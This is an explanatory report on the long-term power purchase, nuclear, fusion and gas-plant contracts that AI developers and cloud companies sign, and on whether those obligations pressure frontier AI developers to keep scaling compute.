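# Long-term energy contracts and the pressure on frontier AI developers to keep scaling

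## How AI developers buy electricity

Companies that train and run large AI models need electricity on the scale of cities and heavy industry, and they or their suppliers increasingly buy it through contracts that last 10 to 20 years. The sellers are utilities, owners of nuclear and gas plants, and firms that build new power stations. The buyers include hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft), data center landlords and, in some cases, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Many of the contracts oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the power. These obligations could push a developer that would otherwise slow down to keep scaling, which means using more and more compute (computing capacity) to train and run successive models. Whether they do depends heavily on who signed the contract and what the signer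 promised to pay for.

### Power and energy

Power is a rate and energy is an amount. A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a site draws electricity at a given moment, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million MWh.

Real sites use somewhat less than that. The consultancy KPMG estimates that AI equipment's peak draw is only 10 to 15 percent above its steady draw, so a site that peaks at 1 GW would use roughly 7.6 to 8 million MWh in a year. Because their demand is so steady, data center buyers look for plants that run around the clock. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects that training a single frontier model will soon take gigawatts of power, and that the US AI sector will need at least 50 GW of capacity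 over the next several years.

### The chain of contracts

The company that signs the power contract is often not the company that trains the model. For example, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the property developer Related Digital announced a site in Saline Township, Michigan, in October 2025 as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Related Digital leads the development of the campus, and the local utility, DTE Electric, supplies the electricity. The utility's customer is Green Chile Ventures LLC, an Oracle subsidiary that contracted for 1,383 MW, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025). OpenAI buys compute from Oracle under a much larger cloud contract, which Latitude Media put at $300 billion. The builder Walbridge had broken ground by June 2026, as Obando (2026) reported in *Walbridge breaks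 ground on $16B Stargate data center*.

OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle's subsidiary Green Chile Ventures pays DTE, and DTE pays for plants, fuel and wires. If OpenAI decided to train fewer models, DTE's claim would still be against Green Chile Ventures, and OpenAI would be affected only through whatever it owes Oracle. The commission made DTE responsible for any cost of serving the site that it cannot recover from Green Chile Ventures. That risk matters because this one customer will raise DTE's load by 25 percent, according to Latitude Media.

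*Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that the state approved contracts for DTE to supply a 1 GW Google data center in Van Buren Township. Google trains its own models, so the same company must pay for the power and decide whether to use it. *Chevron and Microsoft sign power deal for data centre in Texas, US* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes a 20-year agreement for the oil company Chevron to supply dedicated electricity to a data center that Microsoft operates in West Texas. Microsoft builds its own models but also rents compute to Anthropic, so a power contract in Microsoft's name doesn't establish whose models will use the power.

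Anthropic rents most of the compute it uses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists its main suppliers as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with SpaceX, which owns the chips that Anthropic uses under their deals. Under a newer program, Anthropic Direct, outside partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. This exposes Anthropic more directly to electricity costs, though it is not always the utility's customer. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic has guaranteed the power purchase contract of a US colocation provider (a company that rents out data center space) for up to $500 million. Anthropic may therefore have to pay for the provider's electricity if the provider does not.

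Contracts in the same supply chain can also differ greatly in how easy they are to cancel. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites a SpaceX prospectus for a cloud agreement with Anthropic that runs to May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Electricity suppliers are unlikely to offer data centers such flexible terms. A compute customer can therefore cancel while its cloud supplier still owes years of power payments.

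Who signs the power contract depends partly on the buyer's credit. Generators borrow against the buyer's promise to pay, so many prefer to sign with a hyperscaler rather than a smaller company. The law firm Pillsbury explains that in a building with several tenants, the data center's developer usually buys the power and passes it on through the lease, while a single large tenant often buys directly.

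### Types of contract and common terms

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a generator's output at agreed prices. In a physical PPA, the buyer takes title to the electricity and the grid delivers it, so the plant and the data center must be in the same grid region. One example is Amazon's agreement with Talen Energy, which *Beyond the Hype* (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026) describes as giving Amazon up to 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania until 2042. In some regulated markets, a buyer cannot contract with a generator directly, so the utility acts as an intermediary under what lawyers call a sleeved PPA. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, has a similar role for Google. It will buy up to 50 MW from a reactor that Kairos Power is developing and feed the electricity into the grid that serves two Google sites.

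A virtual PPA is a financial contract that can hedge prices but does not physically supply the data center, according to the law firm BCLP (2026). Suppose a buyer and a wind farm agree on a fixed price of $60 per MWh, and the wind farm sells its output on the wholesale market. When the market price is $45, the buyer owes the wind farm $15 for each MWh. When the market price is $80, the wind farm owes the buyer $20. The buyer's data centers still draw power from their local utility, which bills for it separately.

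Pendleton and Schuessler write that Meta's 20-year agreement for the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois buys the plant's clean energy credits, while the electricity continues to go to the regional market. Capacity's *Inside the deals unlocking net-new power for data centres* (2026) described the agreement less exactly, as one for power from the plant. In its effect on Meta's sites, the deal is close to a virtual PPA. Adding Clinton's 1,121 MW to a tally of Meta's data center capacity would therefore count computers that the contract does not power.

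Under a utility service agreement, the data center becomes a customer of the local utility, which obtains the power. Very large customers negotiate special terms, as in the 19-year supply agreement between DTE and Oracle's subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures. The two companies also signed an energy storage agreement, under which Green Chile Ventures pays for 1,383 MW of batteries that DTE will use on its grid. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2026) has since approved the first 332 MW.

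Behind-the-meter power comes from a plant on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so it reaches the site without crossing the public grid. Latitude Media reports that several Stargate sites plan to use gas engines or turbines behind the meter. These plants can also be delayed. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 crews were working on the data center at Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, but construction of the on-site microgrid had not started because the developers were still waiting for a state air permit. Oracle also has a renewable energy plan for the project, but *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits* (Willis, 2026) found that it may not power the site directly. A campus can therefore get its power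 from an on-site plant while the company buys clean energy elsewhere.

Regulators can also block the behind-the-meter route. Amazon first proposed to take Susquehanna's power that way, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected the proposal in November 2024 because it might shift costs to other customers. The version Amazon and Talen announced in 2025 uses the grid.

Two payment terms appear in several of these contract types and matter more to the question of scaling than the type itself:

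- Take-or-pay makes the buyer pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it. Oracle's subsidiary, for instance, must pay DTE for at least 80 percent of its contracted demand. Compute contracts can carry the same term.
- Fuel pass-through makes the buyer bear the generator's actual fuel cost. Anthropic has accepted this for planned on-site gas plants, so if the price of gas doubles, the extra cost falls on Anthropic and not on the plant's owner.

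### Why buyers contract for power before chips

Interconnection is the process of connecting a site or power plant to the grid. The applicant files a request, pays a fee and joins a queue. The grid operator runs a screening study, then more detailed studies to estimate the cost of new lines and equipment, and the two sides sign an interconnection agreement. A project that combines a new data center with a new grid-connected power plant must go through this process twice, often in separate queues. The applicant commonly pays for its direct connection and may share the cost of wider upgrades. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher monthly electricity charges.

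Estimates of how long a grid connection takes vary widely. Pillsbury gives a typical range of 18 to 48 months. KPMG puts the US average at more than eight years and reports queues of 7 to 10 years in some cities in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *Powering Data Centers* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes transmission delays of around a decade in some jurisdictions. The estimates differ partly because Pillsbury's range covers the interconnection process, while KPMG's US average runs from the first request to commercial operation and so includes construction. KPMG's average probably fits generators better than data centers, because "commercial operation" is a term used mostly for power plants.

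Even the low end of that range is at least as long as the lead time for compute, which Anthropic procures 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. Equipment adds to the wait because large gas turbines and transformers are made to order and can take years to arrive. The law firm Troutman (2025) lists transformers among the critical components whose supply is strained, and Latitude Media attributes delays partly to waits for generation, transformers and switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects circuits).

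Chips, by contrast, improve quickly, which is a reason to buy them late. In its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic describes its strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Accelerators are chips built for AI calculation. Operators also have a competitive motive. Capacity describes them trying to lock up new supply before anyone else can, and cites Alphabet, Google's parent, which bought the energy developer Intersect Power for $4.75 billion in December 2025.

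The contracts are long largely because of the seller's financing needs. A power plant takes decades to pay for itself, and lenders want a buyer committed for much of that time. Pillsbury notes that some data center operators and hyperscalers would prefer terms of five to ten years, so that they can adapt as technology changes. A 20-year term is therefore weak evidence that the buyer has a 20-year plan for growth, because the buyer may have accepted it only to get the plant built.

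### Compute deals in gigawatts

AI companies now quote their compute deals in gigawatts. In July 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 GW of chips from AMD (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up a series of such agreements, and ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) puts their combined capacity at 14.8 GW.

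When a chip order is given in gigawatts, the figure describes how much power the hardware would draw if installed and switched on. The order is not an energy contract, because it sets no price per MWh and obliges no generator to deliver electricity. Headlines seldom specify whether the figure covers only the chips or the whole site, including cooling, and "up to" indicates a maximum that the buyer may never reach.

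Adding such figures together risks double counting, because the same gigawatt can appear in a chip order, a cloud agreement, a building lease and a utility contract, each announced separately. Global Data Center Hub points out that the measures of commitment in Anthropic's S-1 also overlap, so they cannot simply be added up.

### Run, refit and grow

The idea that power contracts push developers to keep scaling can mean three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

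The weakest version, the run claim, is that the contracts push companies to keep existing sites running. If most of the electricity bill is due anyway, switching the machines off saves little, and almost any paying use of them is better than none. This seems plausible for whoever owes the bill, which in Michigan is Oracle's subsidiary. But keeping a site running adds no compute, and the site can be used to answer customers' requests without training anything new.

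According to the refit claim, long-term power contracts push companies to put new chips into old sites. Some of Anthropic's power and facility terms run for 20 years, while its equipment leases through the chip company Broadcom run for five, so Anthropic could face three decisions about replacing a site's hardware before the power contract ends. Newer chips generally do more computation per MWh. A developer could therefore keep scaling at a single site for two decades without contracting for more power, and anyone tracking only new power deals would miss that growth.

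The most far-reaching claim is that paying for today's power pushes a company to build more sites and sign for more power. The mechanism is less obvious here, since a fixed bill gives a company reason to use the power it has already bought, and takes up cash that could have paid for expansion. Some contracts do include growth, such as Talen's with Amazon, under which deliveries rise in steps and reach full volume by 2032. Others give the company only a right to expand, which it can let lapse. Meta, for example, has a right to the output of up to six further reactors from the developer TerraPower.

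## Nuclear and fusion purchase agreements

Since 2024, the largest US technology companies have signed several agreements for nuclear power, which runs around the clock and emits no carbon dioxide. Some are 20-year purchases from operating reactors. Others give the buyer a right to power from reactors that nobody has yet applied for permission to build. Companies announce both in gigawatts, so the two are easy to confuse.

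In a Carnegie Endowment study of deals up to March 2026, Pendleton and Schuessler separate 6.9 GW of PPAs from 6.1 GW of partnerships with reactor developers. They stress that the partnerships depend on reactor designs that no company has yet commercialized. The PPA total includes 0.5 GW from reactors that Kairos Power has yet to build for Google, 0.8 GW from a closed plant, and about 0.4 GW from uprates, which raise an existing reactor's output. The rest, a little over 5 GW, comes from reactors that are running today.

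The table lists the main agreements, including several signed since that study, roughly in order of how firmly they bind the buyer.

| Buyer and source | Capacity | Delivery | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Perry and Davis-Besse | 2,176 MW | From December 2026 | 20-year purchase |
| Amazon, Susquehanna | Up to 1,900 MW | Full volume by 2032 | Purchase until 2042 |
| Google, Constellation's existing plants | 2,700 MW | Start date not given | 15-year purchase |
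| Meta, Clinton | 1,121 MW | From June 2027 | 20-year purchase of clean energy credits |
| Google, Constellation uprates | 890 MW | First by 2028 | 20-year purchase, once the work is done |
| Meta, Vistra uprates | 433 MW | 2031 to 2034 | 20-year purchase, once the work is done |
| Microsoft, Crane restart | 835 MW | Second half of 2027 | 20-year purchase, if the plant reopens |
| Oracle, Point Beach | Part of the plant's output | After state approval | Planned subscription |
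| Meta, Oklo | Up to 1,200 MW | 2030 to 2034 | Prepayment and development funding |
| Meta, first two TerraPower units | Up to 690 MW | From 2032 | Development funding |
| Google, Kairos | 500 MW | 2030 to 2035 | Purchases as reactors open |
| Amazon, Indiana | 960 MW | No date | Long-term purchase, if the plant is built |
| Amazon, Cascade | 320 MW, perhaps 960 MW | No date | Right to buy |
| Meta, six more TerraPower units | 2,100 MW | By 2035 | Right to buy |
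| Google, Elementl | 1,800 MW | 2035 | Funding to prepare sites |

### Plants that are already running

Meta's contract with the power company Vistra is among the firmest. Meta will buy 2,176 MW from the Perry and Davis-Besse plants in Ohio for 20 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*. Vistra expects to begin deliveries from Perry in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse a year later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. Both plants already operate, so this part of the deal carries almost no construction risk.

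Meta's contract with Vistra carries a licensing risk. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant's license expires in 2037 (Vistra, 2026), about halfway through the contract. Vistra must win a 20-year renewal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, and says Meta's commitment makes the renewal worth pursuing. The companies did not disclose the price.

Meta's deal for the Clinton plant in Illinois also keeps an existing reactor open. Constellation, which owns the plant and is the largest seller in these agreements, says payments begin in June 2027, when a state program that supports the plant through customers' bills expires. Meta in effect takes over the subsidy. In return, it gets the clean energy credits at an undisclosed price, according to Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA*.

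Google signed two contracts with Constellation in October 2026. The larger, which drew less attention, covers 2,700 MW and requires no new construction because the plants already supply PJM, the grid that serves 13 states in the eastern US and the District of Columbia. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) gives the term as 15 years and reports Constellation's view that the revenue will keep the plants economically viable.

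A few days earlier, Amazon signed a contract with Constellation at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland that combines existing output with new work. *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant* (Mirza, 2026) gives the plant's capacity as 1,790 MW. The deal will allow Constellation to add 190 MW and run the plant for longer. Amazon has not necessarily agreed to buy either amount, so counting the whole plant as its supply could overstate the deal several times over.

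Oracle's arrangement at Point Beach in Wisconsin is weaker for now because the state's Public Service Commission must still approve Oracle's plan to subscribe to part of the output. The plant's two reactors have run since the early 1970s. Oracle says it would cover about $300 million in rising energy costs that other customers would otherwise pay. Dollar figures are rare among these deals, but this one can't be converted into a price per MWh without knowing how much power Oracle will take.

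### Uprates and restarts

An uprate involves replacing equipment such as turbines, steam generators and control systems. The plant already has a site, a workforce and a grid connection, so an uprate is usually faster than building a new reactor. Google's other contract with Constellation covers improvements at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey that will add 890 MW, and Google will buy power under a 20-year PPA.

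World Nuclear News quotes a Google executive describing the agreement as one "to fund nuclear reactor uprates", but Constellation counts the cost, more than $4.3 billion, as its own investment. Both can be true if Constellation pays for the work and recovers the money through the price of the power. Constellation would then carry the risk of delay and overruns, unless the contract lets it raise the price. On October 27, Constellation also announced a conditional federal loan commitment of up to $5 billion for uprates.

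Meta's uprates at Vistra's plants will take longer. Vistra expects to finish the first, at Perry, in 2031 and one more each year through 2034. The uprates will supply 433 MW, about a sixth of Meta's 2,609 MW total from Vistra, which is the usual headline figure.

In September 2024, Constellation announced a 20-year agreement to sell Microsoft about 835 MW from Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. The unit is still closed, so the deal depends on restarting it. Constellation's predecessor operated Unit 1 safely until 2019, when it closed for financial reasons. The partial meltdown of 1979 happened in the neighboring Unit 2.

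Pendleton and Schuessler put Constellation's planned spending on the restart at around $1.6 billion. That is about $1.9 million per MW, compared with at least $4.8 million per MW for the uprates that Google is supporting. The federal government has lent $1 billion toward the restart, and the Department of Energy's *EDF Project* states that Constellation backs the loan with its full credit and balance sheet. Constellation would have to repay the loan even if the restart failed, so it bears most of the construction risk. Microsoft's role is to be a guaranteed customer.

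In June 2026 federal energy regulators allowed Constellation to transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). In August Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, said he expected a restart in the second half of 2027 (Nuclear News, *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*, 2026). The NRC finished its environmental review in September, but Constellation had also requested an exemption and three license amendments to allow operation (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Those requests cover operation only until April 2034. To deliver power for the full 20 years, Constellation will also need the extension to 2054 that it plans to seek.

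There is little experience to judge the schedule by. The Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) found no known case of a commercial reactor generating power again after its owner had begun to decommission it. The restart that was furthest along was at Palisades in Michigan, where the owner, Holtec, paused fuel loading after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that restored plants could be made safe with enough spending, but that this was not happening.

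Google has a similar agreement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020. The owner, NextEra Energy, is restarting the plant, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026) announced federal financing for the restart in September. The National Governors Association's *Powering a New Era of Innovation* notes that Google has agreed to buy the power but has not committed to restarting the plant.

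### Reactors that do not yet exist

Most of the remaining deals involve small or advanced reactors, and here the buyers' commitments vary widely.

Meta has committed money to two reactor designs, one of them from Oklo. It will prepay for power from Oklo, which plans a 1.2 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio, that would need 16 reactors of 75 MW each. Oklo aims to open the first phase as early as 2030 and the rest by 2034. Prepaying is riskier for Meta than an ordinary PPA because it could lose money if Oklo never delivers. Neither company has disclosed the amount of the prepayment.

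Meta is also paying for early development work on two TerraPower reactors that could supply up to 690 MW from 2032. Meta has only a right to the energy from the six that might follow. TerraPower is still building its first plant of this type, in Wyoming, and expects to complete it in 2030. World Nuclear News reported in a September 2026 headline that the engineering company Bechtel had stepped away from a TerraPower project. If the Wyoming plant is late, Meta's reactors will probably be late too, since they use the same design.

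Google's agreement with Kairos leaves more of the risk with the developer. Kairos must develop, build and operate the reactors, and Google will buy the output through a series of PPAs that should reach 500 MW by 2035. The first reactor, a 50 MW plant in Tennessee, will supply the Tennessee Valley Authority. Kairos already has NRC construction permits, which puts it ahead of several competitors.

Amazon's newest deal could become one of the heaviest of these obligations. In October 2026 it agreed with the utility American Electric Power (AEP) and the reactor developer X-energy to explore a 960 MW plant at a former coal site in Indiana. If they build it, Amazon would buy the power under a long-term contract that covers the cost of building and operating the plant, according to *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy* (Walton, 2026). If the contract tracked the actual cost,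 Amazon would bear the risk of overruns instead of the utility. The companies are only exploring the project so far, so Amazon does not owe those payments.

The Cascade project near Richland, Washington, uses the same X-energy reactor and started earlier, but it is hardly more certain to go ahead. Amazon paid for a feasibility phase in 2024 and has the right to buy power from the first four reactors, a total of 320 MW. As of November 30, 2026, the project had no published price, contract length or delivery date, no decision to build, and no permit application at the NRC, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). X-energy hired the engineering company Fluor that month to work on the design. The fuel supply is also uncertain because the reactors need uranium enriched to a higher level than ordinary plants use, and few facilities in the world supply it.

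Google's agreement with the developer Elementl is looser still. Google is providing early capital to prepare three sites of 600 MW each. Elementl will choose the reactor technology later, so a forecast that includes this 1.8 GW in Google's future power supply relies on plants that have not yet been designed.

### What a buyer pays before delivery

A deal to buy power from an unbuilt reactor costs the buyer little at first, because the largest payment is for electricity and is normally due only once the reactor is generating. Before then, the buyer may take a stake in the developer, fund studies and engineering, or prepay for some of the power. The buyer can often split this early spending into stages and stop between them.

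In a quarterly filing cited by Voltgrid News, X-energy describes its arrangements with Amazon in Washington and Indiana as preliminary and dependent on Amazon's development funding. Some of that funding arrives only when X-energy meets milestones, and X-energy pays some development costs that it may never recover. X-energy also warns in the filing that a change in Amazon's priorities could affect both projects at once. Amazon holds shares in X-energy, but they don't entitle it to electricity. Its goal of bringing more than 5 GW of X-energy reactors online by 2039 doesn't oblige it to buy any.

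These projects may well be delayed. Pendleton and Schuessler write that new nuclear plants have traditionally taken 10 to 15 years from planning to operation. The most recent US project, two large reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, finished seven years late. Companies have disclosed little about what a late seller would owe. Under an ordinary PPA, the buyer would not pay for power it had not received, but it would have to find other power in the meantime, perhaps at a higher price. The plant's developer would pay the extra financing costs unless the buyer had agreed to cover them, as Amazon might in Indiana.

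So far the buyers have avoided much of this risk. Pendleton and Schuessler find that hyperscalers prefer to be customers, and that their interest has not produced the financial backing needed for a fleet of new reactors. Microsoft said in 2024 that it did not intend to own or operate power plants.

### Fusion

Fusion plants would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, whereas today's reactors split heavy ones. No company has operated a commercial fusion plant, so these contracts depend on scientific and engineering success as well as construction. Pendleton and Schuessler treat fusion as a hedge that could start to contribute by the mid-2030s.

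Microsoft signed the first fusion purchase agreement in May 2023, with the US company Helion. Helion aimed to start its plant in 2028 and reach at least 50 MW after a year of ramping up. Constellation would manage the sale and transmission of the power. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, said at the time that the company would face financial penalties if it failed to deliver. The contract is unusual because the public knows something about its terms for failure.

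In June 2025 Google agreed to buy 200 MW from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, half the output of a plant the company plans to open in Virginia in the early 2030s. Google has also invested in the company. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI was discussing a large purchase from Helion, though such talks do not bind either side. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested in Helion.

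Microsoft's and Google's fusion contracts total about 250 MW, less than a third of Crane's output. If both plants failed, the buyers would lose a small part of their planned supply, and Google would also lose an investment.

### What the agreements imply about compute

A PPA with a plant on the public grid does not necessarily commit the buyer to running any computers. Crane will feed its electricity into PJM, and Microsoft's data centers will draw theirs from the same grid through their own connections. Orrick's *Microsoft Signs 20-Year PPA with Constellation* (2024) says the agreement is meant to help match the data centers' consumption with carbon-free energy. If Microsoft closed a data center in the region, Constellation could still deliver the power and Microsoft would still have to pay for it, though it might resell what it did not need. If Crane opened late, the data centers could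 keep running on other power from the grid, but Microsoft would have less carbon-free energy to match against their consumption.

Some descriptions of the deal obscure where the power will go. The National Governors Association places a Microsoft data center on the Crane site, whereas World Nuclear News quotes Constellation as planning to return the plant's power to the grid. The difference affects how much can be inferred about compute from the deal, because a data center beside the plant would be a specific facility of a known maximum size, while power bought from the grid could support any use in 13 states.

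Companies outside AI also sign long nuclear contracts. Walmart agreed in June 2026 to buy 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant in Illinois, mainly for a distribution center. Nuclear News reports that all of Constellation's new nuclear PPAs that quarter, including Walmart's, had terms of 15 to 20 years. Companies may sign such contracts to fix their electricity costs or meet climate targets, whatever they use the electricity for.

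The contracts are still some evidence of expected demand. A company that bought 2 or 3 GW for two decades without needing it would be speculating on electricity prices, which is not Google's or Meta's business. Meta also links its Ohio purchases to Prometheus, its very large AI data center in New Albany, because they will supply the grid that serves it. Meta therefore probably expects to use a great deal of power in that region through the 2040s. The purchases don't show how much of that power will go to training new models rather than running existing ones or serving Facebook and Instagram.

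Delivery dates in the 2030s suggest that buyers expect their demand to last beyond the current wave of construction. This evidence is stronger when the buyer has risked more. Meta's 20-year commitment to buy power from uprates that finish in 2034 is better evidence than its right to six TerraPower reactors, because even a company quite unsure about its demand in the 2030s would have good reason to collect cheap options.

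Given the same dates, new reactors will be nearly irrelevant to the models developers train in the next few years. Dominguez has said that existing plants will be the "bedrock" of this phase because data centers cannot wait for new ones. His company sells power from existing plants, so he has an interest in that view, but the construction schedules support it.

Nuclear power also covers only a modest share of what the industry expects to need. Pendleton and Schuessler calculate that the deals in their count would supply about 102 million MWh a year if all were completed. In their mid-range case, they project that US data centers will need 560 million MWh in 2035. Google's two October contracts with Constellation would add roughly 28 million MWh a year if the plants ran 90 percent of the time, bringing the total to a little under a quarter of projected demand. At an illustrative price of $100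 per MWh, all of this power would cost about $13 billion a year, compared with the more than $700 billion that hyperscalers were on course to spend on data centers in 2026.

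## Gas plants, utility service and minimum bills

New reactors will open too late for the data centers companies are building now, so utilities are meeting much of the new demand with gas. A utility that builds a gas plant for one data center spends the money long before the customer has paid for the plant. If the customer later uses less power than planned, or leaves, the loss can fall on that customer, the utility's shareholders or its other customers.

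### How one customer's plant reaches everyone's bill

A regulated utility pays for a new plant with money from lenders and shareholders. Once the plant is running, the state regulator lets the utility collect the cost from its customers over the plant's life, plus a profit on the unpaid balance. When the plant serves one data center, the utility usually signs a contract requiring that customer to pay enough each year to cover the plant's annual cost. Those payments reduce what other customers have to pay.

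A minimum bill protects other customers fully only if the contract lasts as long as the plant. Suppose a plant costs $1.5 billion and the utility recovers the cost in equal amounts over 30 years. If the data center leaves after 15 years, $750 million is still unrecovered. The utility may be able to use the plant for other customers or sell its output. If it can't, the plant becomes a stranded asset, meaning one whose cost the utility can no longer recover as planned, and regulators must decide who absorbs the loss.

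### Meta's first three plants in Louisiana

Meta's largest data center campus, Hyperion, is in Richland Parish in northern Louisiana. In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission allowed the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, to build three gas plants for the campus, with a total capacity of 2,262 MW. Entergy first estimated that the plants would cost $3.2 billion.

The commission approved the plants under a settlement that Entergy reached with the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) describes the plants as "system resources" for all of the utility's customers. Under the settlement, Entergy can start recovering the cost of each plant through general rates soon after it opens, but the commission can still review whether Entergy spent the money prudently.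 The settlement explicitly does not approve the power contract with Meta's side, although other customers depend on that contract to offset the plants' cost.

The contract runs for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, according to *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), which the environmental law group Earthjustice filed for two opponents of the project. Entergy says the minimum monthly charges will cover the annual cost of the new infrastructure during the contract. But the plants should last 30 years, so roughly half of their cost could still be outstanding if Meta's side does not renew.

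Entergy has a reasonable answer for these first three plants. Its representative said they could replace aging generators in 2041 and called them "a gift paid for by Meta," according to BizMagSB. R. Lane Sisung, a witness for the commission's staff, told commissioners that leftover costs were possible but unlikely, News From The States reported. Both views depend on Louisiana needing the plants anyway by the time the contract ends. A group of the state's large industrial power users, including major oil, gas and petrochemical companies, opposed the proposal because of the risk to existing customers, S&P Global reports.

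### A four-year lease on the buildings

Two months after the vote, Meta moved the campus into a joint venture that would develop and own it. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent of the venture, and Meta kept 20 percent. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion and said it would lease the buildings for an initial four years, with options to extend. Earthjustice, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives 2033 as the earliest year Meta could leave.

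Meta's lease and the power contract are separate. Entergy's customer is Laidley LLC, which Meta owned when the commission voted and which the joint venture now owns. If Meta left the buildings in 2033, Laidley would still owe Entergy the minimum charges. Earthjustice therefore overstates the change when it argues that the lease leaves Meta bound for four years instead of 15.

It is less clear whether Laidley could pay. Earthjustice describes it as a shell with no apparent income, and its new parent as having no assets beyond the data center. Meta had guaranteed part of Laidley's obligations, up to a cap. Earthjustice contends that the guaranty may be unenforceable now that Meta is no longer the parent. A guaranty does not automatically lapse when the guarantor sells the company, so whether Meta is still bound depends on the wording. It's also unclear whether Entergy or the joint venture's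 lenders would be paid first if the money ran short.

Leaving would be expensive for Meta too. It has promised to pay the joint venture a capped amount if it gives up a lease during the first 16 years of operations and the campus has lost enough value. The promise protects investors rather than electricity customers, but it gives Meta a reason to stay and keep paying for rent and power.

In January 2026, Earthjustice's clients asked the commission to investigate the new arrangement. The commission declined in February, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

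### Seven more plants

In March 2026, Meta and Entergy agreed to a much larger expansion. Entergy plans seven more gas plants totaling more than 5,200 MW, plus batteries and about 240 miles of high-voltage lines. All ten gas plants would add more than 30 percent to the capacity of Louisiana's grid, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta's Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026) reported that Entergy's parent company now expects to spend $57 billion on capital projects over four years, almost a third more than it had planned, largely because of the gas plants for Meta.

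*Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (Arbaje, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the terms, written by a critic, Paul Arbaje of the Union of Concerned Scientists. It gives an estimated cost of $12.9 billion for the seven plants. That is about $2.4 million per MW, compared with $1.4 million per MW in the original estimate for the first three. The new contract would start in 2028, before all the plants are finished, and run for 20 years.

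| Agreement or asset | Length |
|---|---|
| Meta's building leases | 4 years, with options to extend |
| Power contract for the first three plants | 15 years, with up to three 5-year extensions |
| Expected life of those plants | 30 years |
| Proposed power contract for seven more plants | 20 years from 2028 |
| Time to pay off the four new plants in Richland Parish | 20 years |
| Time to pay off the three in Pointe Coupee Parish | 32 years |

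Entergy expects customers' payments to cover about 75 percent of the cost of the new plants and batteries by the end of the contract. Arbaje estimates the remaining quarter at $3.4 billion. If Meta ended the contract early, Entergy could ask to keep the plants and charge other customers for the unpaid cost. It would have a motive to do so, since it earns a return of about 9.7 percent on such investments.

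Meta's minimum charges would cover the plants' capital cost, the return to investors, fixed operating costs, taxes and insurance. They would not cover fuel, major maintenance or the fees for reserving space on gas pipelines. Entergy recovers those costs through a separate charge on all customers, including Meta, which pays according to its use.

Some of those costs stay the same however much power Meta takes. Suppose Entergy pays $100 million a year to reserve pipeline space, and Meta uses 40 percent of the electricity and so pays $40 million. If Meta halves its use and nobody else changes theirs, its share falls to 25 percent. Meta then pays $25 million, and everyone else pays $75 million instead of $60 million.

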